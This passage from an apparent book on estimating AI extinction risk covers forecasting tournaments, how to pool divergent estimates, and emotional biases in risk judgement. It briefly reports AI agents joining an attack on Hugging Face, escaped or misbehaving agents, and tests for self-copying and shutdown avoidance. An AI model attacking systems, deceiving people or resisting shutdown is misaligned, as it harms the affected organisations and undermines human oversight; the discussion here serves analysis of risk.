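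Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. The rule did well partly because many questions were about slow changes, or about unlikely events that didn't happen. Its success is weak evidence about extinction, which no trend in past data would reveal.

Knowledge and practice still help, since members of the public did much worse than either group. But accuracy on the 38 questions was not clearly related to estimates of long-term risk.

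The institute has reported that participants who were best at predicting other participants' forecasts tended to give lower estimates of every catastrophic risk, which favours the sceptics. Skill at predicting other people's opinions may be a sign of good judgement, but someone can have that skill and still share their mistakes.

More of the tournament's questions will be settled in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. If he has said so, that would again suggest that the experts better understood the speed of progress, though not necessarily the danger.

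### Why eight weeks of argument changed so little

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together the two groups that Karger described, 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 who were sceptical. This was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The concerned participants were all specialists, while nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. Both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning either extinction or a collapse that would keep the population below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

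After eight weeks, the concerned group's median had fallen from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%. Little of even this small change came from the discussion. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

Neither misunderstanding nor a lack of effort explains the result. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, and the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, while the median concerned participant spent 31.

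The participants also looked for "cruxes", meaning questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute calculated that the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points, or by about 5%.

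Part of the reason is mathematical. People should not expect new evidence to raise or lower their own estimates on average. So if two people agree on how likely each possible answer to a crux is, they should expect learning the answer to leave the gap between their estimates unchanged on average. They can expect it to bring them closer only if they disagree about those probabilities.

Suppose a concerned person at 20% thinks METR has a 50% chance of finding these abilities, and would move to 25% if it did and 15% if it didn't. A sceptic at 0.12% thinks the chance is 10%, and would move to 1% if METR found them and 0.02% if it didn't. If the chance is 10%, as the sceptic thinks, the concerned person will end up at 16% on average, which closes 20% of the gap between them. If it is 50%, as the concerned person thinks, the sceptic will end up at 0.5% on average, which closes 2% of the gap.

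The participants disagreed more deeply about what happens once AI is powerful. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would surpass human thinking in almost all economically relevant fields by 2100. But the concerned group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, compared with 2450 for the sceptics. The sceptics reasoned from how slowly the world usually changes, while the concerned group reasoned from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. This is again a choice between reference classes, and the evidence that would settle it may arrive too late to be useful.

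Some of the disagreement may have little to do with AI. In the 2022 tournament, people who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for biological risks and nuclear weapons, which suggests they hold a general view of how fragile the world is. In the adversarial collaboration, both groups said they would learn a lot from whether their peers had changed their minds by 2030. This is reasonable if the peers have seen new evidence, but a group whose members are all waiting for each other may change its mind late.

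Field found a similar split among 111 AI experts. Some saw AI as a controllable tool and others as an uncontrollable agent. Only 21% had a fair knowledge of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. Those who knew the idea were less likely to believe that future AI will be a tool without its own goals (29%, compared with 41% of the others). Field suggests that some experts are sceptical because they don't know the research on AI safety.

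Unfamiliarity with the idea probably explains only a little of the disagreement. The correlation between knowing the idea and thinking that people overstate the risk was −0.23, so one accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. Causation could also run the other way, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration also knew the arguments well and remained sceptical.

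In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to split the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast into claims, and compared thousands of pairs of opposing arguments. On existential risk, about 40% of the basic disagreements were over causes and effects, 26% over forecasts, 19% over current facts and 11% over values.

LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, both regard extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to become more capable gradually, and thinks well-behaved AI systems will help people recover from failures. Yampolskiy expects AI systems to start modifying themselves, and thinks a single failure could be final.

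Experts can disagree about AI's benefits without disputing the evidence. Eugenia Kuyda, who develops AI companions, argued on a podcast that they can make people less lonely. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman did not dispute her results, but considered human company preferable. Better data on loneliness would not settle their disagreement, because it is about what counts as a good relationship.

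The podcast's guests are not a representative sample of experts, and the reasons people give in public may differ from the ones that persuaded them. Still, Koçak and colleagues' result gives some hope for the debate about extinction. Researchers can test some claims about causes now and compare the forecasts with what happens later.

### Who gets asked, and who pays them

Before the Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the median audience member put the risk from AI between 40% and 60%, about ten times the 2023 median among AI researchers. Kestin and Soares think the difference probably reflects who chose to come, along with AI's progress since 2023 and the wording of their question, which assumed that development would continue unimpeded. Before the talk, 93% of the audience agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with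 about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey.

It doesn't take much selection to produce such a result. Suppose that 100 people in a town of 1,000 put the risk at 50% and the other 900 put it at 5%. If 30% of the worried people attend a lecture on AI doom and 2% of the others do, the audience will contain 30 worried people and 18 others. The median estimate in the audience will be 50%, although the town's is 5%.

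Selection also affects panels of experts. About 42% of the experts in the 2022 tournament, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had been to a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as a serious danger. A commenter on the institute's announcement noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so the experts who remained may have been unusually committed to the subject. Participants in the adversarial collaboration were chosen because they disagreed, so its 20% and 0.12% represent two opposing camps and don't show how many experts belong to each.

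AI researchers are also a self-selected group, and it is hard to tell which way this shifts their answers. People who expect AI to achieve little seldom make a career of it, while those who expect it to kill everyone may refuse to work on it or join a safety team. The AI Impacts survey probably under-represents researchers at the leading companies, since those companies now publish less at the conferences where it finds its sample.

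Money and reputation can also influence what experts say. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes interviews that the non-profit Palisade Research recorded with current and former employees of AI companies. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more, a risk he considers absurdly high. His colleague Mary Phuong encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI laboratory pays her. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and acknowledges that members of safety teams are over-represented.

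These incentives push in different directions. A company may benefit if customers think its product is powerful enough to be dangerous, but suffer if regulators think so. Safety researchers depend on funders who take the risk seriously, and critics of "AI hype" also have an incentive to please their readers.

A motive to make a statement can weaken it as evidence without making it false. Suppose 20% of employees who believe the risk is high would say so in public, and 2% of those who don't believe it would say the same. A public warning would then have a likelihood ratio of 10 in favour of the speaker being sincere. If a marketing advantage raised the 2% to 10%, the ratio would fall to 2.

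Resigning is a bigger sacrifice than giving an interview, so it is better evidence of sincerity. When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, he said that it and OpenAI were gambling with people's lives, and we can be fairly sure that he meant it. His sincerity doesn't show that he is right, since colleagues with access to similar information decided to stay, and employees who stay rarely make the news.

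### Should equals meet halfway?

Even after allowing for selection and incentives, a forecaster may find two people who seem equally well informed and equally good at judging the evidence. Philosophers call such people epistemic peers. In David Christensen's example, two friends work out their shares of a restaurant bill in their heads. Both are usually right, but today one gets $43 and the other $45. Neither has good reason to prefer their own answer just because it is theirs. On the *equal-weight view*, each should now consider the two answers equally likely.

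This view applies only if the friends have seen the same bill and each judges the other's reliability on grounds independent of the dispute. Otherwise anyone could dismiss an opponent simply for getting this question wrong. The view also allows exceptions for absurd answers. If one friend calculates a share larger than the whole bill, the other can assume that the calculation is wrong.

On the *steadfast view*, someone who has judged the evidence correctly may keep their conclusion when a peer disagrees. Thomas Kelly, who has defended a version of this view, argues that the equal-weight view gives too little importance to the evidence itself. If the evidence supports 20%, someone who correctly reached that figure has no reason to abandon it because a peer arrived at 0.12% through bad reasoning.

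Both sides usually feel confident that they have judged the evidence correctly, including the person who made the error, so confidence alone isn't enough to justify staying steadfast. Staying steadfast is easier to defend for someone who can point to a specific mistake in the other person's reasoning or who knows a relevant fact that the other doesn't.

The two groups in the adversarial collaboration met some of the conditions for equal weight, since they discussed the same arguments and understood them. But Adam Elga, who defends the equal-weight view, points out that people who disagree about a large and complicated question usually disagree about many related ones too, so they seldom regard each other as peers. The sceptics, for example, doubted that theoretical arguments with many steps are much use for forecasting, so they had a reason to give less weight to people who rely on such arguments.

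That reason can be tested. If people who trust long theoretical arguments make worse forecasts on other subjects, the sceptics are right to discount them. The Forecasting Research Institute lists this among the questions it would like to study. Until someone answers it, each side is defending its position partly with an assumption the other rejects.

Most people who want a view on AI have not spent 80 hours on the arguments, so they have little reason to stick to their own view. A sensible default is to give equal weight to the views of people who have. They should depart from it when they learn something relevant about one side, such as that it has a better record on similar questions.

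### Turning 20% and 0.12% into one number

Giving two estimates equal weight still leaves a choice of how to average them. The arithmetic mean of 20% and 0.12% is 10.1%. The main alternative is to convert both to odds, multiply them and take the square root:

√(0.25 × 0.0012) ≈ 0.0173,

which is a probability of 1.7%. This is the geometric mean of odds. The answers differ by a factor of six, although both methods treat the two groups equally.

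The arithmetic mean is right if one of the groups is correct and we have no idea which. If one of two identical bottles has a 20% chance of containing poison and the other has a 0.12% chance, someone who picks one at random and drinks from it has a 10.1% chance of drinking poison. This is a natural way to think about the two groups' estimates, because they rest on opposing views of how the world works.

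A drawback of the arithmetic mean is that it barely depends on how low the lower estimate is. The mean would still be about 10% if the sceptics had said one in a billion. In a group of ten, a single person who says 99% guarantees an average of at least 9.9%, however carefully the other nine have thought.

The geometric mean of odds makes more sense if both groups are looking at the same evidence, and each is as likely to overstate the odds by some factor as to understate them by that factor. Their errors then tend to cancel. The geometric mean also fits well with Bayes' rule. If new evidence has a likelihood ratio of 3, we get 4.9% whether we update both estimates and then pool them, or pool them and then update the result.

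With the arithmetic mean, updating first gives 21.6% and pooling first gives 25.1%. The two agree only if we also give more weight to the group that thought the new evidence more likely.

The geometric mean has the opposite weakness, because it is very sensitive to tiny estimates. If the sceptics had said one in a billion, it would fall from 1.7% to about 1 in 63,000, and a single estimate of zero would make it zero. Since the format of a question can change people's smallest estimates enormously, it's risky to let those estimates decide the result.

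Both methods can fail when forecasters have different evidence. If two people start at 2% and each independently discovers something with a likelihood ratio of 3, both will estimate 5.8%, so either average is also 5.8%. But someone who knows about both discoveries should multiply the original odds by 9, which gives 15.5%.

More often, forecasters rely too heavily on the same sources. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put AI Impacts' question to 241 language models from 33 developers. He warns that their answers are not independent and probably echo their training data, which include published surveys of experts. A forecaster who added them to an average as 241 separate opinions would mostly be counting the surveys again. The same problem arises, to a lesser degree, with people who read the same blogs and work in the same few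 offices.

The weight given to each group can matter as much as the formula used to combine their forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute invited 11 people from each side, but the equal numbers are not evidence that the two views are equally plausible. Someone who gives the concerned group a 20% chance of being right and the sceptics 80% gets a weighted arithmetic mean of 4.1%.

There is evidence for pooling forecasts. In the 2022 tournament, the median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's, though no more accurate than the trend. This is a reason not to adopt the estimate of whichever expert seems most impressive, at least on short-term questions.

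We should report the spread alongside whichever average we use. If one group of experts puts a risk at 20% and another puts it at 0.12%, the arithmetic mean of the two figures is about 10%, nearly the same as if both groups had said 10%. The average alone suggests a moderate consensus, even though the typical member of either group believes the risk is far from 10%. Research that showed which group was right could also be very valuable, because it would move the average to 20% or almost to zero.

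The spread in experts' estimates can also make their disagreement about what to do look larger than it is. Many of the sceptics thought their own estimates were worryingly high. One saw no reason for governments to respond differently to a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity than to a 25% chance.

Our forecaster's 3.2% lies between the two pooled figures, so the experts' estimates give no clear reason to raise or lower it. The comparison is also rough, because the groups counted collapse as well as extinction and made their estimates three years before the Hugging Face incident. But 3.2% now looks too precise. The forecaster could instead say "about 3%" and add that informed people who have studied the same arguments give figures from 0.1% to 20%.

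## How fear and enthusiasm change the estimate

The forecaster's estimate of about 3% and the experts' estimates above and below it may depend partly on how people feel about AI. Even without new evidence, fear can raise an estimate of danger and enthusiasm can lower it. Psychologists have studied how this happens, mostly with older technologies and more recently with AI.

### Why a frightening technology seems less useful

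When people rate technologies, they tend to give the riskier ones lower scores for benefit. If risk and benefit are in fact related, the riskier technologies should be the more useful ones, because people seldom keep using something that is dangerous and does little for them.

In *The affect heuristic in judgments of risks and benefits*, Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) proposed that people rate both the risks and the benefits of a technology by how they feel about it. They called this the affect heuristic, because psychologists use "affect" to mean a good or bad feeling. In one experiment, participants answered under time pressure, which leaves less room for analysis, and the inverse relationship between their risk and benefit ratings grew stronger. In another, participants received information meant to make a technology such as nuclear power seem better or worse overall, and their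 ratings of both risk and benefit changed.

*Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (Efendić, Chandrashekar and colleagues, 2022) repeated the second experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. They rated the risk and the benefit of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives from 1 to 10, then read a short text about each technology and rated it again. Some read only that the risks were high, and others only that the risks were low, the benefits high or the benefits low. The table shows how the rating that the text did not discuss changed.

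| What the text stressed | Average change in the other rating |
|---|---|
| High risk | Benefit fell by 1.01 |
| Low risk | Benefit rose by 0.74 |
| High benefit | Risk fell by 0.62 |
| Low benefit | Risk fell by 0.14 |

The first three results fit the affect heuristic, but the last does not, because a text that makes a technology less attractive should also have made it seem riskier. That text did lower the ratings of benefit, so participants had taken it in. Efendić and colleagues suggest that news of small benefits may not stir much feeling. Participants may also have known that useless technologies are rarely very dangerous.

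The changes are modest, at most about one point on a ten-point scale. The researchers also report strong correlations, −0.87 in the American sample and −0.84 in the British one. But each is calculated from only twelve results, one for each combination of text and technology, so they don't show how closely any individual's two ratings are related.

The experiments also do not prove that emotion is the cause, as Efendić and colleagues stress. They compared ratings before and after participants read the texts, but did not show that the feelings a text aroused produced the change. Some participants may have taken "risky" to mean "bad" and "beneficial" to mean "good", which would produce the same pattern even if they felt nothing.

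Whatever the cause, the effect can lead a forecaster to count one piece of evidence twice. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 doubled our forecaster's odds that AI is hard to control. The attack is almost no evidence about whether AI will bring large economic gains by 2035, and if anything it makes them slightly more likely, since the agents were evidently capable. A frightened forecaster who also halved the odds of those gains would cut that estimate from 24% to 14% without learning anything about the economy. An enthusiast makes the opposite mistake by concluding that a chatbot must be safe because it is so helpful.

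### How experts and the public rate AI

In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2025), Brauner, Glawe and colleagues looked for the same pattern in attitudes to AI. They wrote 71 short statements about what AI might do within ten years, and asked 119 academic AI experts and 1,100 members of the German public to rate a random 15 each. Participants rated how likely each development was, how risky for them personally, how useful, and whether it would be good or bad overall. The table gives some of the average ratings, on a scale from −100 to +100.

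| In ten years, AI… | Likelihood: experts / public | Risk: experts / public | Benefit: experts / public |
|---|---|---|---|
| destroys humanity | −76 / −20 | 31 / 42 | −76 / −29 |
| knows everything about me | 35 / 44 | 74 / 61 | 9 / −22 |
| drives cars by itself | 60 / 69 | −11 / 36 | 55 / 22 |
| destroys many jobs | 57 / 46 | 46 / 49 | 13 / −14 |
| threatens my professional future | −28 / −18 | −13 / 15 | 6 / −20 |

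Only about 25 experts rated each statement, so their figures for single statements are rough. On average across all the statements, the public saw more risk than the experts did (35 versus 19) and less benefit (−5 versus 15).

People who saw more risk in AI also tended to see less benefit, with a correlation of −0.64 among the public and −0.30 among the experts. Both groups' overall judgements depended more on benefit than on risk. A one-point increase in perceived risk lowered the public's overall rating about half as much as a one-point increase in perceived benefit raised it, and the experts' rating about a third as much. This doesn't mean that either group gives danger too little weight, because a point of risk and a point of benefit aren't equal amounts of harm and good.

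The inverse correlation isn't proof of an error either, because a system's reliability affects both its risks and its benefits. Suppose one doctor has watched a diagnostic program miss tumours, and another has watched it find tumours that colleagues had missed. The first will rate it risky and useless, the second safe and useful, and both may be reasoning well from what they have seen.

The design of the survey could also have produced some of the correlation. Someone who happened to receive several grim statements, such as "destroys humanity" and "divides society", would average high on risk and low on benefit, whatever they felt about AI in general. The choice of the 71 statements could have contributed too. If researchers find uses of AI that are neither risky nor useful too dull to include, then any use on the list with little benefit must be risky, and risk and benefit will look inversely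 related even if they aren't. Brauner and colleagues acknowledge this second problem, but argue that it need not distort the differences between people.

People can see AI as both useful and dangerous. *Beyond Risk Reduction* (2026) analyses interviews with 6,617 Chinese adults, who on average rated AI's benefits at 4.97 out of 7 and its risks at 4.50. Those who knew more about AI tended to see more of both. People who perceived more risk were also slightly more willing to accept AI products (a correlation of 0.11). The analysis leaves out the 36% of respondents who answered "do not know" to a key question, and they may feel differently about AI.

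Feelings about AI also vary with its use. In *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust* (Nikolova and Angrisani, 2025), 1,491 Americans read about recent advances in language, medicine and dating, half of them about advances in AI and half about other scientific work. Readers trusted the AI advances less, with the smallest gap in medicine and the largest in dating. Of the factors the researchers measured, fear explained the most of the gap in language, and excitement explained the most in medicine. But the two groups read about different discoveries, so some of the gap may have had nothing to do with AI.

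### Dread, and forgetting the odds

In 1987 the psychologist Paul Slovic reviewed studies in which people had rated dozens of hazards. People most dreaded hazards that seemed uncontrollable, involuntary and able to kill many at once, such as nuclear accidents. The more they dreaded a hazard, the riskier they judged it and the more strictly they wanted governments to regulate it.

Suppose driverless cars would cut a country's road deaths from 1,000 a year to 600, but software faults that nobody in the car could correct would cause all 600. Voters might be so much more alarmed by those deaths than by ordinary crashes that they banned the cars, and 400 more people would then die each year. Dread is sometimes justified, though. A hazard that could kill everyone at once deserves more concern than one that kills the same number on average in separate accidents, because people can learn from the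 accidents.

Strong feelings can also make people ignore how likely an outcome is, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls probability neglect. In one experiment he draws on, Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked students to imagine they might receive a painful electric shock and say how much they would pay to avoid it. The typical student offered $7 to avoid a 1% chance of the shock and $10 to avoid a 99% chance. When students imagined they might lose $20 instead, the offers were $1 and $18, much closer to the expected loss.

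Neglecting probability can lead to alarm, as when someone would support the same ban on AI research whether the chance of extinction was 10% or 1 in 10 million. It can also lead to complacency, as when an official hears that a disaster is "unlikely" and treats a 5% chance like one in a million.

*Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) analysed the public's answers to the German survey separately. Perceived risk and benefit together accounted for 96.4% of the variation in how good or bad the public judged the 71 developments to be, and perceived likelihood had no significant relationship with those judgements. This is not evidence of probability neglect, because participants were asked to assume that each development would happen and so were right to ignore its likelihood.

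### Dangers that are easy to remember

People often judge how common something is by how easily they can think of an example. In 1999 Sunstein and the economist Timur Kuran described how this can spread a belief through a society, a process they called an availability cascade. A report about a danger makes the danger easier to remember, so more people mention it. Others take their concern as evidence, or repeat it because doubting it in public would make them look callous. The growing concern leads to more reports.

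People saw many examples of AI agents misbehaving in the summer of 2026. By November, when network faults disrupted several large American organisations, the homeland security secretary was willing to repeat the explanation that a superintelligence was responsible. Hardly anyone would have thought of that a few years earlier. Hopes can grow in the same way. After a month of headlines about AI solving mathematical problems, a reader may feel that a cure for cancer must be close, even though a cure, unlike a proof, needs clinical trials.

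An academic interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* pointed out that the "wonderful stories" in books about superintelligence make the danger easy to talk about but don't make it the greatest one. Slow dangers, such as people gradually handing decisions to machines, make poor stories, but that isn't evidence that they are small.

### Reasons for feeling too safe

Most people think bad things are more likely to happen to others than to themselves, which psychologists call optimism bias. Both groups in the German survey thought AI would probably destroy many jobs but rated a threat to their own professional future as unlikely, which may be an example of this bias. A translator who expects AI to replace most translators but makes no plans of her own may well be complacent.

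The averages alone don't show bias, though. If AI eliminated 20% of jobs, the losses would be large, but 80% of workers would still have been right to expect to keep their jobs. Also, half of the public sample was over 51, so some may have expected to retire before AI could replace them.

People also tend to underestimate growth that builds on itself. Something that doubles every four months will be 64 times as large after two years, but someone who adds the first four months' increase each time will expect it to be only seven times as large. It is also a mistake to assume that growth will continue for ever. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) include the tendency to underestimate such growth, called "exponential growth bias", among the reasons why warnings about extinction have failed to produce lasting public pressure, along with people's reluctance to think about death. They found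 that concern rises more when messages are about jobs, relationships and mental health. Their organisations want more public involvement in AI policy, so they have good reason to find out which messages work, but a message's effect on concern doesn't show how likely the harm is.

Feelings also don't grow in proportion to the size of a harm, which psychologists call scope insensitivity. In a survey from the early 1990s, people said they would pay about $80 to save 2,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. If a minister feels equally troubled by an AI-assisted attack that might kill a thousand people and one that might kill a million, and spends the same on preventing each, the minister is probably complacent about the larger one.

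Both groups in the German survey rated an AI that "knows everything about me" as riskier than one that "destroys humanity". This may be an even starker case of people failing to feel a difference in scale. But both groups also considered the first AI much more likely, and many people may have reasonably included likelihood in their ratings of risk. The survey can't separate these two explanations.

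Loyalty to a group can bias people in either direction. In 1979 Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty the same two studies, one suggesting it deterred murder and one suggesting it didn't. Each side found the study that agreed with it more convincing and looked for faults in the other study. Both sides then reported holding their views more strongly.

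Money and careers may influence experts, but people also want to keep their friends. An engineer whose colleagues laugh at "doomers" may search a report on escaped agents for mistakes, but immediately accept the company's announcement that it has fixed the problem. Someone whose friends all work on AI safety may do the reverse. People in either group who change their minds may keep quiet, which makes the group seem more united to its members than it is.

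### Do stories of extinction distract from present harms?

Some critics think fear of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI already does. In 2023 the journal *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" because AI poses risks today. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a reply to that editorial, asks why people shouldn't care about both.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the critics' claim in three experiments with 10,800 people, most American and the rest British. One group read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about present harms, such as bias and misinformation, or about benefits, and a control group read no headlines. Everyone then rated various dangers and benefits of AI.

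The headlines about existential risk led people to rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the first experiment, people who read these headlines also rated AI as slightly more capable of causing present harms, though the third experiment gave only weak support for this. Every group considered present harms more likely than existential ones.

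One result did suggest distraction. In the second experiment, the headlines lowered ratings of the impact of present harms by 0.42 points out of 10. But the researchers had registered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, and at the usual 5% threshold, that many tests would produce three or four "significant" results by luck even if none of the effects existed. After they corrected for this, the result was just short of significant (*P* = 0.051). The third experiment, which was larger, found no such fall.

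Taken together, the experiments are good evidence that a few headlines don't make ordinary readers care much less about present harms, though someone could defend the critics by citing only the second experiment or oppose them by citing only the third. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* adds that Hoes used the dismissive phrase "sci-fi doom" when she announced the result, so she probably wasn't favouring the people who worry about AI doom.

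The experiments don't settle whether concern about catastrophic risks distracts institutions from present harms. If a ministry has ten people working on AI and moves four of them to catastrophic risks, only six are left for bias and fraud, even if the public is as concerned about these as before. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the result leaves open what happens to research funding and regulators' attention.

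Critics who say that worry about extinction distracts from present harms need to show more than that the worry and the neglect grew at the same time. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers the claim that talk of extinction creates hype and attracts investment. It suggests a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT attracted the investment and the investment then made people worry. Even if the talk did attract investment, critics would still have to show that this reduced the effort to address present harms.

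### When a feeling is evidence

In *Affect, Risk, and Decision Making*, Slovic and his colleagues argue that people shouldn't ignore their emotions when they estimate a risk. They distinguish "risk as feelings", which is fast and instinctive, from "risk as analysis", which uses logic and scientific reasoning. Feelings can draw on experience that a person can't put into words. Patients with damage to parts of the brain that connect emotion with choice often make disastrous decisions, even though their intelligence is intact.

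Likelihood ratios can show when a feeling deserves weight. Suppose an experienced engineer has felt uneasy before 60% of the software launches that later failed and 15% of those that went well. Her unease has a likelihood ratio of 4, so her company would be foolish to ignore it, even if she can't explain it.

She earned that ratio by seeing how hundreds of launches turned out, and nobody has had that kind of practice with extinction. Someone who has felt anxious about AI every day for three years would probably have felt the same whether or not AI was going to cause a catastrophe, so the anxiety has a ratio close to 1. A sudden change in feeling is better evidence. If an engineer who is normally relaxed becomes alarmed after watching a new system work, she should try to find out what she noticed. Once she has, she should update on that observation and not count the feeling as well.

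People can also learn what they value from their emotions. Someone may dread a future in which machines make every important decision, even if everyone in it is healthy and rich. Statistics on deaths and incomes wouldn't measure what that person thinks would be lost. The dread is a reason to count that future as worse, but not to consider it more likely.

The same applies to hope. A researcher's excitement about a drug designed with AI may reflect years of experience with both successful and failed drugs, while an investor may be excited only because the researcher is.

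### Checks and how well they work

Learning the names of these biases gives little protection against them. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reviewed earlier research on reducing bias and found that telling people about bias was the cheapest method and the least effective. Methods that require active participation work better.

To limit the effect of feeling on the estimates, a forecaster can list the evidence first and then give each item two likelihood ratios, one for a specific danger and one for a specific benefit. Estimating danger and benefit separately isn't enough, because participants in the affect heuristic experiments also answered separate questions about risk and benefit. Our forecaster gives the July incident a ratio of 2 for AI being hard to control and about 1 for large economic gains. The small rise in software releases gets a ratio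 of 0.5 for those gains and about 1 for AI being hard to control. If every item that raises the estimated danger also lowers the estimated benefit, feeling may be influencing the ratios.

Nobody seems to have tested this exact procedure, but parts of it have indirect support. Since time pressure strengthened the inverse relationship, taking more time may weaken it. Estimating specific events also leaves less room for a general impression of good or bad than rating something as "risky" or "beneficial" does.

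Asking the same question on different days helps too, because giving a second answer makes people reconsider the first. If a forecaster puts the chance of extinction at 2% on a calm morning, 3% a week later and 6% after a frightening documentary, the spread shows how much mood may matter. Combining the three estimates by taking the geometric mean of their odds gives 3.3%. But if the documentary contained new facts, the forecaster should update on those facts instead of averaging the estimates.

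Another check is to ask whether the same evidence would seem as good if it pointed the other way. In 1984 Lord, Lepper and Elizabeth Preston tried this with people who had strong views on the death penalty. Telling them to be fair and unbiased made little difference, but the bias largely disappeared when the researchers told them to ask at each step whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had found the opposite.

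Investigators of the Hugging Face attack, who relied on records from OpenAI, reported that about 700 agents joined the attack and that agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. Someone who accepts the first finding but dismisses the second because the company supplied the records is applying a double standard. A better reason to trust the second finding less is that it is harder to rule out hidden deception than to count attackers. This reason is about the method, so it applies equally to someone who hopes the finding is true.

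The check is for judging the quality of evidence, and it doesn't require equally strong evidence for opposite conclusions. Someone who considers extinction unlikely should still want stronger evidence to believe it is coming than to believe it isn't.

Training in forecasting has the best evidence behind it. Chang and colleagues tested it from 2011 to 2015 in tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence agencies. Volunteers answered 100 to 150 questions a year, such as whether Russia would test a long-range missile by a certain date. The researchers randomly assigned them to a control group or to less than an hour of training in principles such as starting from a reference class. Trained volunteers' Brier scores were 6% to 11% better than the control group's.

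That improvement is larger than it sounds, because much of a Brier score is due to chance. If a forecaster says 40% and the true chance is 20%, the expected score is 0.20, and only 0.04 of that comes from the forecaster's error. Improving the score by 10%, to 0.18, would halve the part due to error and move the forecast from 40% to about 34%.

The training had several parts, and the researchers don't know which helped. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015), which covers 743 participants over two years, found that intelligence, political knowledge, open-mindedness and working in a team also predicted better forecasts. About two thirds of the participants in the later tournaments had some graduate education, so the benefit might be different for other people. The questions were about politics and economics over months, so the results can't show that training improves estimates of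 extinction by 2100.

People can practise on questions about AI that will soon have answers, and score the frightening claims separately from the hopeful ones, because a combined score could hide both too much fear and too much enthusiasm. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance to each of 50 unrelated AI dangers, and only 4 of them happen. If 20% was right for all of them, 4 or fewer would happen only about 2% of the time, so the forecaster has probably been too fearful. If the forecaster also gives a 20% chance to each of 50 hoped-for benefits, and far fewer than 10 arrive, too much enthusiasm is the more likely problem.

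## Comparing gains and losses on one scale

Our forecaster gives about a 3% chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 and a 24% chance that it makes the US economy at least 10% more productive by 2035. To judge whether AI is worth the risk, we also need to measure how bad extinction would be and how good the gains would be on the same scale.

The usual way to combine probabilities with values is to calculate the expected value, which is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. This is easy for bets because the outcomes are already in pounds, but somebody has to choose the units for measuring how bad extinction would be.

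### Why money is a poor scale

Suppose AI would either kill everyone or multiply everyone's consumption, meaning the goods and services they use, by 55. If only expected consumption mattered, people should accept a 98% chance of extinction, because a 2% chance of 55 times today's consumption is worth 1.1 times today's consumption on average.

Hardly anyone would agree to that. The calculation assumes that a life is worth no more than the goods a person consumes and that the 55th helping is as valuable as the first.

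Economists estimate the value of life from what people give up for safety. Workers who accept $1,000 less in pay to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying act as if a life were worth $10 million. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones applies that figure to a 40-year-old American with 40 years left to live, which makes each year worth about $250,000. Average consumption is around $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six times yearly consumption.

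The figure describes how people treat small risks. Someone who accepts $1,000 to face a 1 in 10,000 chance of death might refuse any sum to face a 50% chance, so applying the figure to large risks of extinction is questionable.

### How quickly extra consumption loses value

An extra £1,000 means more to a cleaner than to a millionaire. Economists use the risk aversion coefficient, γ (gamma), to describe how fast the value of extra money falls as a person's consumption rises. When consumption doubles, the value of one more pound is divided by 2 to the power γ, so it halves if γ is 1, falls to a quarter if γ is 2, and falls to an eighth if γ is 3.

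People can estimate their own γ by imagining a coin toss that either doubles their consumption for life or cuts it, and deciding the largest cut they would risk. That cut is 50% for someone with a γ of 1, 33% if γ is 2, and 24% if γ is 3. Economists who infer γ from people's behaviour often get about 1.5, which corresponds to a cut of 40%.

Jones gives each year of life a value that depends on consumption *c*:

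*u*(*c*) = *ū* + *c*^(1−γ) / (1 − γ).

If γ is 1, the last term becomes the natural logarithm of *c*. Being dead has a value of 0, and today's average consumption counts as 1. The constant *ū* is set so that a year of life is worth six times consumption today. The table shows the formula's values for higher levels of consumption.

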